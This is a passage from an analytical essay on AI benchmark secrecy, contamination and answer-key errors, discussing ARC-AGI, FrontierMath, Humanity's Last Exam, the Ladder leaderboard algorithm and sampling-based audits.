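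Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests and rejected the hypothesis that public ones saturate faster. The EvalEval Coalition (2026), the research group behind the study, made a stronger claim in its slides. It listed private test sets under "Myth Busting" and wrote that they had "no protective effect" once the general character of the questions became known.

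The data cannot support so strong a statement, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Imagine the best possible result for secrecy, in which none of the four was saturated. Someone who picked four of the 60 benchmarks at random would still get four unsaturated ones 6.5% of the time:

(31 × 30 × 29 × 28) / (60 × 59 × 58 × 57) = 0.065

So even this result would have missed the usual 5% threshold. Comparing average index values helps little. If the index has a standard deviation of about 0.35, which is plausible on a scale from 0 to 1, the true difference between public and private tests would have to be about 0.5, half the scale, for a study of this size to detect it four times out of five. Akhtar and colleagues also ran a regression that controlled for age, size and other properties, but it relied on the same four private tests. Their study leaves open whether secrecy slows saturation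 moderately, greatly or not at all.

Hiding a test might not do much to prevent saturation. A hidden test still gets easier as models improve, and developers can target it once they know its style or learn about it from repeated scoring. The GSM1k results allow a small test of this because they cover the same models on a public test, GSM8K, and its hidden counterpart, GSM1k. The saturation index for the five best scores is 0.76 on GSM8K and 0.75 on GSM1k, so the new hidden test was already about as saturated as one that had been public for three years.

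Yi-6B-Chat scored 8 points lower on the hidden test. Preventing inflated scores is a different benefit from keeping a benchmark useful for longer, and the saturation index measures only the latter. LiveBench, which its owners update regularly to limit contamination, has an index of 0.99, with the top models clustered around 79%. The index doesn't show whether that 79% is inflated.

Contamination can make a test look less saturated. Suppose five models each truly solve 80% of a 1,000-item benchmark. Their scores are identical, so the index is 1. If one of them has memorised a fifth of the items, its score rises to 84% and the index falls to 0.84. The benchmark now seems better at separating the models, even though the difference in scores comes only from memorisation.

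Schmon argues in *Measuring the Ruler* that the same benchmark can support different conclusions about different systems, depending on what their developers optimised them for. On this view, a score of 90% might be good evidence of reasoning in one model and poor evidence in another, and saturation is a reason to ask again what the scores mean. A harder test wouldn't answer that question by itself, but comparing a model's benchmark score with its score on fresh questions helps answer it for that model.

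### Publishing the questions in a protected form

Secrecy makes a benchmark harder to audit, so some researchers have looked for ways to publish the questions while limiting the damage from contamination. *How Can I Publish My LLM Benchmark Without Giving the True Answers Away?* (Ishida, Lodkaew and Yamane, 2025) proposes a method that makes cheating visible. The benchmark's owner writes questions with several correct answers, picks one at random for each question, and publishes only that one as the key. For example, an arithmetic problem could end with an instruction to add either 0 or 1 to the result. If the result is 18, both 18 and 19 are correct, but the key contains only one of them.

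A model that solves every problem will still match the key only half the time on average, because nothing in the question reveals which of the two correct answers the owner picked. Without access to the key, a model's expected score is therefore at most 50%. On 400 items, the standard error at that score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 points. A score of 60% is four standard errors higher, and luck would produce it less than once in 20,000 attempts, so a model that scores 60% has almost certainly had access to the key. Ishida and colleagues report that the method detected contamination accurately across a range of benchmarks and models.

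Anyone can run such a test and read the questions, and anyone who can solve a problem can check that the published answer is one of the correct ones. The method has some important blind spots, though. Suppose a model truly solves a share *p* of the problems and has memorised a share *m* of the keys. Its expected score is

*m* + (1 − *m*) × *p* / 2

A model that can solve every problem reaches 60% by memorising a fifth of the keys. But a model that can solve only 30% of the problems would have to memorise more than 41% of the keys to pass 50%. If it memorised a fifth, it would score 32%, the same as a model that solves 64% and has memorised nothing. The 50% threshold therefore works best for detecting memorisation in strong models, and can miss a large inflation in the scores of weak ones.

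The method also does not detect a developer who trains a model on the published questions using answers worked out independently. The resulting model could score at most 50%, the same as an uncontaminated model with perfect skill. The random keys add noise, so for a model that truly solves 80% of the problems, an owner would need six times as many items to estimate that rate as precisely as with an ordinary key.

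Al-Lawati and colleagues argue that owners should release benchmarks in a form that models can answer but cannot learn from. A transformer, the design behind most language models, turns a prompt into a large set of intermediate numbers, called the *key-value cache*, which it uses as it writes each new token. Under their proposal, the owner would run every question through a chosen "anchor" model, then publish the cache, one further set of internal numbers for the last token, and the correct answer in plain text. The questions would stay secret, apart from a few samples. A model could continue from the cache to produce an answer, but ordinary training would not be possible without the question's text.

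Each model has its own internal numbers, so other models could not use the anchor's cache directly. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest that evaluators translate it with a mapping computed from the two models' weights. They cite experiments in which researchers joined parts of different networks with little loss of performance. But they have not built such a benchmark, and nobody knows how well the translation would preserve scores. A model that resembles the anchor might score higher simply because its translation was more accurate, which would undermine comparisons between models.

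The protection is also doubtful. Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge that attackers have recovered prompts from key-value caches, though they say this works much less well on newer designs. A simpler attack might be to load the cache into the anchor model and prompt it to repeat the question. Where privacy matters most, Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest that the anchor's owner withhold its weights and provide the encoding as a service, but outsiders would then depend on a trusted party again. A developer could also train on the test deliberately without seeing the question, by holding the published cache fixed and adjusting a model's weights until it produced the published answer. This would not happen by accident when someone collects text from the web, so the format might still be useful against unintentional contamination.

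The format also has practical limits. The uncompressed cache for 100,000 tokens takes up 50 gigabytes with Llama 2 7B, an older open model, although Al-Lawati and colleagues think compression could reduce this to 350 megabytes. The format suits single questions with fixed answers much better than long conversations or tasks in which a model acts and sees the results. It does not work for models that aren't transformers. Endpoints normally accept text rather than caches, so the developer of a closed model would have to cooperate or run the test itself.

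Outsiders would have as much trouble finding mistakes in these questions as in those of a private test. Al-Lawati and colleagues propose checking that the anchor model gives similar answers to the encoded and the original questions. This check could show that the encoding works, but a question with a wrong answer key would pass it as easily as one with a correct key.

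## ARC-AGI and its levels of test secrecy

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Its owner, the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, divides the puzzles into three sets with different levels of secrecy. Anyone can download the public set. The foundation runs selected companies' models on a second, semi-private set, and it keeps the third for a yearly competition in which entries have no internet access.

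### From coloured grids to games without instructions

In one of the public puzzles, each input is a grid with green lines on a black background. The output is the same grid with every black area enclosed by green turned yellow. The solver has to work out this rule from a few pairs of inputs and outputs, typically three, and has two attempts to produce the output for a new input. Models receive the coloured squares that people see as digits, so a row of green, black and green is 3, 0, 3, and becomes 3, 4, 3 once the gap is yellow.

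Every puzzle has a different rule. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) states that solving them takes only concepts that children learn before about age four, such as objects and simple counting. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same format but harder rules, and people need about five minutes for a typical puzzle, compared with 30 seconds in the earlier version.

The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third version as a set of small video games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the controls. To score each level, the foundation divides the human baseline number of actions by the model's number and squares the result, so a model that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25%.

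### Who may run what

| | Public | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the test | Anyone | The foundation | Kaggle, a website for data-science contests |
| What can take it | Any system | Mainly closed models, through endpoints | Complete programs that competitors hand in |
| Internet access | Yes | Yes, but no web search | None |
| Limits | None | $10,000 per run, on paper | 9 or 12 hours on a few graphics cards |
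| ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | More than 1,000 | 120 | 120 |
| ARC-AGI-3 games | 25 | 55 | 55 |

Teams entering the competition must submit everything their program needs, including the model's weights. Kaggle runs the program offline, so it can read the private puzzles but cannot send them to anyone. This excludes every model that outsiders can use only through an API, and the modest hardware excludes most large models. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry built on an open model with 176 billion parameters, which had to be heavily compressed to fit on four graphics cards for ARC-AGI-2 and on one for ARC-AGI-3. In June 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* listed the competition's computing budget as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each.

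Prize winners must publish their solutions, so outsiders can read a winning program and run it on the public puzzles, though not on the private ones used to score it. In 2024 a team called MindsAI had the highest private score on ARC-AGI-1, 55.5%, but did not release its code. The paper *ARC-AGI-2* reports that the prize went instead to a team with 53.5%.

The semi-private set is meant for closed models. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize requires their developers to agree not to retain any of the data, but acknowledges that some may leak anyway. The foundation chooses which models to test. It accepts commercial endpoints only from companies with revenue above $10 million a month, reasoning that a company with so many customers has to build a generally useful model rather than one tuned to a puzzle test. Independent researchers can also request a run if their whole system is open source.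 They may use the internet and call endpoints, but the run must take less than 12 hours and cost no more than $10,000.

The foundation has not kept to that limit for the leading models. Its runs of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games cost between $17,000 and $50,000 each, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At $26,000, a run costs about $475 per game.

### Scores in late 2026

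The competition's best private score on ARC-AGI-2 was 24.03% in 2025. Yi-Chia Chen won in December 2026 with 91.25%, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed the 85% needed for the Grand Prize. Tufa Labs won on ARC-AGI-3 with 72.56%.

By keeping out closed models, the competition used to exclude much stronger systems. In late 2025 the foundation verified a score of 54% on ARC-AGI-2 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro inside a special harness, more than twice the best offline score, though it cost $31 per puzzle instead of 20 cents. A year later an offline program scores above 90%, so the strictest secrecy no longer limits this test to weak systems.

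No leading model scored above 0.5% on the semi-private games of ARC-AGI-3 at the launch in March 2026. The foundation wanted a fair comparison, so it gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. OpenAI objected in July, reporting in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that its model did far better if it could keep its earlier reasoning between moves and condense long histories. The foundation now publishes two scores. One uses a standard harness, in which models can carry forward only the notes they write, and the other uses the memory features that the developer built for its own model.

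| Model | Standard harness | Developer's memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The gap between the columns is larger than most gaps between models. The left column is better for comparing the models under equal conditions, and the right column is better for estimating what a customer could get out of each. The competition score of 72.56% belongs in neither column, because Tufa Labs built its system for these games and ran it on a different set of them.

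Outsiders cannot inspect the semi-private set for faults like those in SWE-bench Verified, but GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score shows that every game in the set can be won. The foundation also requires at least two members of the public to solve each puzzle or game independently before including it, which should catch most wrong answer keys.

Outsiders depend on the foundation for the rest. It publishes its test code, its settings and recordings of models playing. Three academics review its policy, but not individual results. AI companies are among its donors, but under the policy donors get no access to hidden puzzles and no say over what the foundation publishes.

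### Gaps between the sets

A gap between public and hidden scores on ARC-AGI-1 was not clear evidence of memorisation. In June 2024, ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* said that the public evaluation puzzles seemed easier than the private ones, although the organisers had meant them to be equally hard. They suggested contamination and overfitting as possible causes, but also small samples and a lack of calibration.

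ARC-AGI-2's evaluation sets were calibrated to reduce differences in difficulty between them, and ARC Prize puts the remaining difference at less than one percentage point. The foundation accepts an independent team's score only if the results on the public and semi-private sets are within three points of each other. This rule is strict for sets of 120 puzzles. If a system truly solves half of such puzzles, the difference between its two scores has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so an honest entry could easily fail.

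The foundation has contradicted itself about the difficulty of the public ARC-AGI-3 games. *ARC-AGI-3* says that they are materially easier than the hidden ones, while the current policy says that they are harder than the semi-private ones. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, cites only one pair of scores for a leading model. GPT-5.6 Sol got 13.33% on the public games and 7.78% on the semi-private ones, which fits the claim that the public games are easier. The foundation watches the gap between public and semi-private scores for signs of leakage, and how to read that gap depends on which set is harder. Equal scores would be a warning if the public games are easier, whereas a higher semi-private score would be expected if they are harder. The gap will also stop being informative once models score close to 100% on both sets.

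### Where the organisers suspect targeting

While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, the foundation noticed the phrases "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning. ARC-AGI uses those colours for those digits, but the prompt had not mentioned colours or the name of the test. The model must have learned the colour code in training. Chollet and colleagues concluded that ARC data was well represented in the training data, and that models were now overfitting to ARC-AGI-1 and 2, whether intentionally or not. They could not say how much this had raised the scores.

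The colour code is public, so its appearance is not evidence that hidden puzzles leaked. The organisers worry that a developer can train for the hidden puzzles without seeing them. It can have a model invent and solve millions of puzzles in the style of the public ones, check the solutions by program, and train on the reasoning that succeeded. If the hidden puzzles resemble the public ones, some of the invented puzzles will be close to them. The winning team of 2025 relied heavily on invented puzzles, openly and within the rules. Cruz and Aji make the same criticism of any benchmark that pairs a public test set with a private one, because developers can still over-optimise for the type of task.

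The foundation therefore made the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3 unlike the public ones, and published only a few games. It also hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers had not seen. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another game. The foundation will not report scores from the public games on its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

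The rise from 0.5% to 99.9% on the semi-private games within six months still needs explaining. The foundation regards it as real progress and has reported no sign of a leak. Running GPT-6 Astra on the private games, which have never passed through a developer's endpoint, would help test this, but the rule that protects those games doesn't allow it. Tufa Labs' result shows that a system can do well on hidden games without such a leak, but it doesn't show how Astra reached its score.

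### How a hidden test leaks through its scores

Each score that a test's owner reports reveals some information about the test, even if no outsider has seen the puzzles. Suppose a competitor has 100 versions of a program, each of which can solve half of all such puzzles. On 120 puzzles, the standard error of each score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 120), or 4.6 percentage points, so some versions will score well above 50% by luck. If the scores are independent, the best score will be about 61% on average. The competitor keeps that version, but it will still average 50% on new puzzles. The effect is smaller for real versions of one program because they tend to fail on the same puzzles.

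The effect can build up if the competitor changes one thing at a time and keeps each change that raises the score. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt gave an extreme example in *The Ladder* (2015). A competitor who has never read the 1,000 yes-or-no questions on a test submits 1,000 sheets of random answers, discards those that score below half, and answers each question by a majority vote of the rest. The remaining sheets are each right on about 51.3% of the questions, but the vote combines hundreds of these small advantages and scores about 71%, though the competitor has gained no ability to answer new questions.

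Competitors would be able to raise their ARC-AGI scores by adjusting their entries step by step, but not by guessing at random, because a random grid is practically never correct. In 2024 they could see their private scores while the contest was running, and ARC Prize (2024) counted 17,789 entries. The next year the live leaderboard showed semi-private scores instead, and ARC Prize promised to report results on the private set only once, after the contest had closed.

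Frieder's entry reached 75.56% on the live ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard in 2026. If that version was in the final ranking, it lost at least three percentage points, since the winning score there was 72.56%. With so few games, a drop of this size could be due to chance, but it shows why a live score should not decide a prize.

### The Ladder algorithm

Blum and Hardt proposed a way to keep a live leaderboard honest without a second test set. The organiser chooses a step size, say five points, and starts with a published best score of zero. For each new entry, the organiser then does the following:

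1. Compute the entry's score on the hidden test, without revealing it.
2. If it beats the published best by more than the step size, round it to the nearest multiple of the step size and publish that as the new best.
3. Otherwise, show the old best again.

Here is how this would go for five entries from one competitor on a test of 120 puzzles:

| Entry | Puzzles solved | Hidden score | Score the competitor sees |
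|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50.0% | 50% |
| 2 | 64 | 53.3% | 50% |
| 3 | 57 | 47.5% | 50% |
| 4 | 67 | 55.8% | 55% |
| 5 | 70 | 58.3% | 55% |

On an ordinary leaderboard, the competitor would see that entry 2 beat entry 1 and would build on it, though a difference of four puzzles may be luck. Under the Ladder, entries 1, 2 and 3 get the same published score. With five-point steps, that score can change at most 20 times, however many entries there are, so the competitor can learn little from it.

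Blum and Hardt proved that, with high probability, the published best stays close to the true performance of the best entry so far, whatever strategy the competitor follows. For *k* entries and *n* items, and a suitable step size, the error is at most proportional to

(log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3)

The number of entries appears only inside the logarithm, so a hundred times as many entries make little difference. On an ordinary leaderboard, the voting trick produces an error that grows with √(*k*/*n*).

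The guarantee is useful only for large tests, however. With 100 entries, the expression comes to about 0.05, or five points, on a test of 100,000 items, but to 0.43, or 43 points, on a test of 120 puzzles, which is too loose to be useful. The Ladder may still work much better than its worst case on a small test, but ARC Prize's approach of scoring a separate set once is simpler and does not depend on this bound. The Ladder also withholds real improvements that are smaller than a step, which would frustrate competitors. It does not address contamination or invented look-alike puzzles, because neither depends on leaderboard feedback.

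### How much harm reuse does in practice

Hardt has since helped to show that competitors overfit much less than the theory allows. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Rebecca Roelofs, Hardt and colleagues examined more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that used one test set for a live leaderboard and another for the final ranking, as ARC Prize later did. They found little evidence of substantial overfitting to the live set. Most competitors seem to submit changes they have some reason to believe in, rather than combining random answers by vote.

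ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, is a harder case because researchers tuned their models to the same test images for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set by the original procedure. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models stayed in nearly the same order. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one, whereas the most recent models should have lost the most if the older scores had come mainly from fitting the old images. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder pictures. In *ImageNot* (2024), Olawale Salaudeen and Hardt trained the main ImageNet models from scratch on a dataset of quite different objects with noisier labels, and the ranking again came out the same.

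Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable, and that he calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He puts more weight on rankings than on scores, because a model that beats another on one test set often beats it on a different one, even though its score may change.

That defence is weaker for today's language models. The ImageNet models had all trained on the same images, so any advantage they drew from the benchmark was roughly equal. Language-model developers choose their own training data, and if only one of them trains on a million invented ARC puzzles, its model can outscore a better one. A possible remedy is to give every model the same practice before the test, as Hardt did with Dominguez-Olmedo and Dorner on MMLU and GSM8K. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language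 Model Rankings* (2025), Guanhua Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt tried this on 61 models and 24 benchmarks, and the rankings on different benchmarks then agreed much better. But evaluators would need the developers' cooperation to train the closed models at the top of the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard.

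## Finding errors in the questions of FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam

FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam both turned out to contain many errors. Few people can answer their questions, which makes a wrong answer key much harder to catch than in ARC-AGI, where a puzzle takes a few minutes to solve and the owner could have members of the public check every answer. Epoch AI keeps nearly all of FrontierMath hidden, while the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam published 2,500 questions.

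### Who paid for FrontierMath and who could see it

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, November 2024) introduced the benchmark, a set of hundreds of new, unpublished maths problems. More than 60 mathematicians helped develop it, and a typical problem would take a specialist hours or days. Each answer is a large number or another mathematical object that a program can check and that a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing. None of the six models tested solved more than 2% of the problems.

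On 20 December OpenAI announced its model o3 and said it had solved more than 25% of the problems. A new version of the FrontierMath paper, released that day, acknowledged OpenAI's support. This surprised many of the mathematicians, because nobody had told them that OpenAI was paying. They had signed non-disclosure agreements and had instructions not even to email each other about the problems.

The following month, Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and had access to them and their solutions. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else. It also needed permission to publicly reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked for this before the November launch but got an answer only shortly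 before the o3 announcement. Even then, Epoch AI did not say who owned the problems or who could see them.

The agreement never prohibited Epoch AI from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch AI told a few of them and later acknowledged that it should have told them all. It promised that in future it would disclose funding and data access from the start.

Epoch AI also said that it was finishing a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would get the questions but not the solutions. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, in early 2026 OpenAI had all 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3, the main part of the benchmark, and the solutions to 237 of them. In Tier 4, a later set of research-level problems, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 unpublished problems, with their solutions. Epoch AI held back the questions and solutions for the other 20.

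### What critics said, and the replies

Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's founders, responded to early criticism by saying that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. Critics wanted this in writing, though one contributor pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could check a written promise either. Others worried that even without training on the problems, OpenAI could test many experimental models on them and keep whichever changes raised the score. OpenAI staff said that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3 at all.

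Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, thought OpenAI's score was legitimate and that the company had no incentive to lie about it. But he said Epoch AI could not vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on problems OpenAI had not seen.

In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer thought Glazer was naive. He argued that a researcher caught lying in science loses their career, but a technology company in a winner-take-all market may only need a lie to last until it has beaten its rivals. Romer also called the planned holdout an illusion, because OpenAI would have the questions and could pay mathematicians to solve them, an advantage no other developer would have. He predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch AI assess o3 independently.

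That prediction was wrong. In April 2025 Epoch AI published its own result for o3, which TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* puts at about 10%. The gap between this and OpenAI's 25% does not prove cheating, because the two tests differed. OpenAI ran a pre-release version of the model on 180 problems, while Epoch AI's run covered 290. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may also have used a better harness or more computing time.

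Romer's objection to the holdout was sound, and it still applies to Tiers 1–3. The 20 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI held back entirely are a better safeguard. Epoch AI has also become more open about its funding. It mentions OpenAI's funding and access on its results pages, and it disclosed that xAI had paid it to evaluate Grok 4.

### What the held-out problems can reveal about leakage

Epoch AI randomly chose which main-set solutions to withhold from OpenAI, so a model that did much worse on those problems would probably have memorised some of the other solutions. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the main-set problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those OpenAI lacked. Epoch AI reports that neither difference is statistically significant.

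The comparison uses too few problems to rule out much. The ten-point gap in the main set has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the true gap could plausibly be as large as 25 points, or slightly favour the held-out problems. With groups this size, the comparison would detect a true gap of about 21 points four times out of five. Under the formula given earlier, a model that truly solves 42% of the problems would gain 21 points by memorising 36% of the solutions. If it had memorised only a tenth of them, the comparison would usually not detect it.

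The comparison gets weaker as models improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the best FrontierMath score at 94% by September 2026. A model that can solve 94% of the problems without memorisation can gain at most six points from it, and about 50 held-out problems are too few to detect a gap that small.

Some kinds of leakage would leave no gap between a model's scores on the two parts. If OpenAI had hired mathematicians to solve the held-out problems, as Romer suggested it could, its model's scores might have risen equally on both. Tuning a model to the general style of FrontierMath might have the same effect.

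Even the 20 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI fully withheld from OpenAI have been only semi-private since Epoch AI first ran companies' models on them. *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that staff entered the problems by hand into the web apps for GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Grok 4 Heavy. GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems across two runs, including five of the 20 withheld ones. That is mildly reassuring about the first runs, but running the model sent the questions to OpenAI's servers. For one Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, Epoch AI used another company's servers instead of the developer's for data security.

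A holdout also cannot protect a problem whose solution is already in the literature. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The problem's author did not know about the preprint.

### How Epoch AI's estimate went from 5% to 42%

Part of the rise to 94% came from corrections to the problems. Before launching the benchmark, Epoch AI had experts review each problem and others review a random sample again. About one problem in 20 needed correcting. Besiroglu and colleagues compared this to the error rates of other major benchmarks and said Epoch AI would expand its reviews and its rewards for finding errors.

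In January 2026 Epoch AI fixed two Tier 4 problems, one with a faulty grader and the other with a faulty question. It also corrected the wording of one of the few public problems. Several models had been answering 281,718,171,540, which was the right answer to the problem as originally worded.

That May, Epoch AI reported in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that human reviewers would check them. A month later, it released a second version. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI had corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. Of the 338 remaining problems, 12 are public.

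Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical". A slip in one condition of a problem can change the answer, and the grader then marks correct solutions to the problem as written wrong. Scores rose across the board with the new version, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The record on the old Tiers 1–3 had been 50% a few months earlier, but the difference cannot be attributed to better models alone. If every faulty problem in the old version was impossible, the maximum score there was about 57%.

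The measured error rate probably rose from 5% to 42% mainly because the 2024 reviewers missed errors that were already there. Checking a proof that looks right is easier than solving a hard problem from scratch, but it also makes the author's mistakes easier to overlook. Epoch AI added problems after that first review, and the later ones may have had more errors. Chance in choosing the 2024 sample is very unlikely to explain the rise. Even with a sample of only 20 problems, a true error rate of 42% would produce one error or none only about three times in 10,000.

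### Humanity's Last Exam and the chemistry audit

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of expert-level questions in many academic subjects. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced it in January 2025 for the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI. The organisers published the questions with their answers and kept a separate set private to check whether models were overfitting to the public ones. According to Scale AI, 13,000 questions went to human reviewers and 3,000 were included in the first public release. The current version has 2,500.

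The organisers wanted questions that the leading models could not answer, so they tried each one on several models and accepted it only if the models failed. This rule also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have a wrong answer key, and the models can solve 80% of the sound ones. The models will fail only 190 of the 950 sound questions but nearly all of the 50 faulty ones, because a right answer won't match the key. The share of faulty questions rises from 5% of those submitted to about 21% of those accepted.

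The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and that the organisers did not require a full check of the answer. Careful reviewers could have removed the faulty questions.

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, noticed strange answers while testing its own system on Humanity's Last Exam. In July 2025 it published a check of all 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. According to *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025), an agent called Crow searched published papers for evidence for and against each official answer, and independent experts also assessed the answers. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 29% of the answers and supported about half. For the remaining fifth, the verdict depended on how one read the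 question. If all the contradicted answers are wrong, someone who knew every correct answer would score about 71% on these questions.

One question in Humanity's Last Exam asked which noble gas made up the smallest share of terrestrial matter in 2002. The official answer is oganesson, an artificial element. Physicists have made only a few atoms of it, and these decayed in about a millisecond. Chemists expect that it would be a solid at room temperature and more reactive than the other noble gases, so it is doubtful whether it belongs in the question. In the online forum comment *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong*, Metacelsus complained that the question writers had aimed for "gotchas" over depth.

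The organisers responded by September with their own check. Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with the official answer to 18% of questions in a subset centred on health. Counting every question with at least one dissenting expert raised the figure to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result. Much of the dispute was therefore about how many experts must object before a question counts as faulty. Either share is large enough to matter for a benchmark on which a few points can separate the leading models.

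FutureHouse released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam that had passed its check. A team at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, later produced a revised version of the whole exam. Anyone reading a score on the exam now has to find out which version it comes from.

Outsiders were still finding errors in September 2026. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of how models reason, closely reviewed 99 physics questions that required several steps of reasoning and found 16 whose official answer was incorrect or physically impossible. It also dropped 11 questions during later labelling, some because the problem contradicted itself. Three of the 11 described imaginary universes without giving enough rules to determine an answer. The 99 questions were not a random sample, so the 16% error rate cannot be generalised to the physics questions as a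 whole. The researchers reported the errors to the organisers.

### Who could find the errors

| | FrontierMath | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| First release | November 2024 | January 2025 |
| Questions anyone can read | 12 | 2,500 |
| First large audit to report | May 2026, by the owner | July 2025, by an outside group |
| Time since release | 18 months | 6 months |
| Share found faulty | 42% of all problems | 29% of 321 chemistry and biology questions |
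| Who can check the audit | Epoch AI, and partly OpenAI | Anyone |

FutureHouse needed nobody's permission to check Humanity's Last Exam, and it had a practical reason to do so, since bad answer keys were lowering its own system's score. Most developers who ran into errors in FrontierMath saw only that their models had failed. OpenAI could compare its models' answers with most of the solutions, so it could have spotted bad keys long before its competitors, though whether it did is not public.

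Better tools may also partly explain the one-year difference. By 2026 models had become good enough to find errors in research-level maths, and an outside group with the same problems might not have found the errors much sooner. Publishing Humanity's Last Exam did not lead to a quick and complete repair, while Epoch AI eventually checked its whole benchmark and replaced it with a single corrected version. But nobody else can judge whether Epoch AI's 135 corrections are right, whereas a chemist who thinks FutureHouse was wrong about a question can check the papers and dispute its finding.

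### Checking a hidden test by sampling

A benchmark's owner could let a trusted auditor examine some hidden items without publishing any. The owner would first lock the full list of items, for instance with a *hash commitment*, a short fingerprint of the file that no longer matches if anyone changes an item. The auditor would then draw items at random, so that the owner could not choose the best ones. Specialists would solve each item without seeing the official answer, compare their answer with it, and settle any disagreement. The auditor would then publish the number of faults.

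If a share *e* of a large benchmark is faulty, the chance that 50 randomly drawn items are all sound is

(1 − *e*)^50

An auditor who finds no errors in 50 randomly chosen items can say with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below about 6%, because at a rate of 5.8% a sample of 50 would contain no errors only 5% of the time. One error in the 50 would raise the limit to about 9%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 items with no errors. If two specialists each spent a day on every problem, checking even 50 questions like those in FrontierMath would take 100 person-days.

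The calculation assumes that the auditor recognises every error. If FrontierMath's problems had the same error rate in 2024 and 2026, the first reviewers noticed only about one error in eight. If reviewers that unreliable found no errors in 50 items, we could conclude only that the true error rate is below about half. It would help to plant some known errors in the sample and count how many the specialists find.

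A low average error rate can also hide a high error rate in one subject. If a tenth of the items are about algebraic geometry, a sample of 50 will contain about five of them. Even if all five are sound, that is compatible with an error rate of up to 45% in that subject. The auditor could draw a separate sample from each subject, but would then have to check many more items.

Even a good sample of 50 FrontierMath problems would leave 288 unread, and the auditor could not tell the owner which of those to repair. The auditor also could not learn from the error rate whether a developer had seen the problems, whether the owner ran every model fairly, or whether the problems measure the ability to do research. To address the concerns of FrontierMath's critics, an auditor would have had to read the contract with OpenAI as well as check the maths.

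AI models can now check a whole benchmark, as they did for Epoch AI, but this may make the benchmark less secret. A closed model's operator would probably receive the answers as well as the questions, so the auditor would do better to use a model with published weights and send only the suspect items to human specialists.

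## Private testing and selective publication on Chatbot Arena

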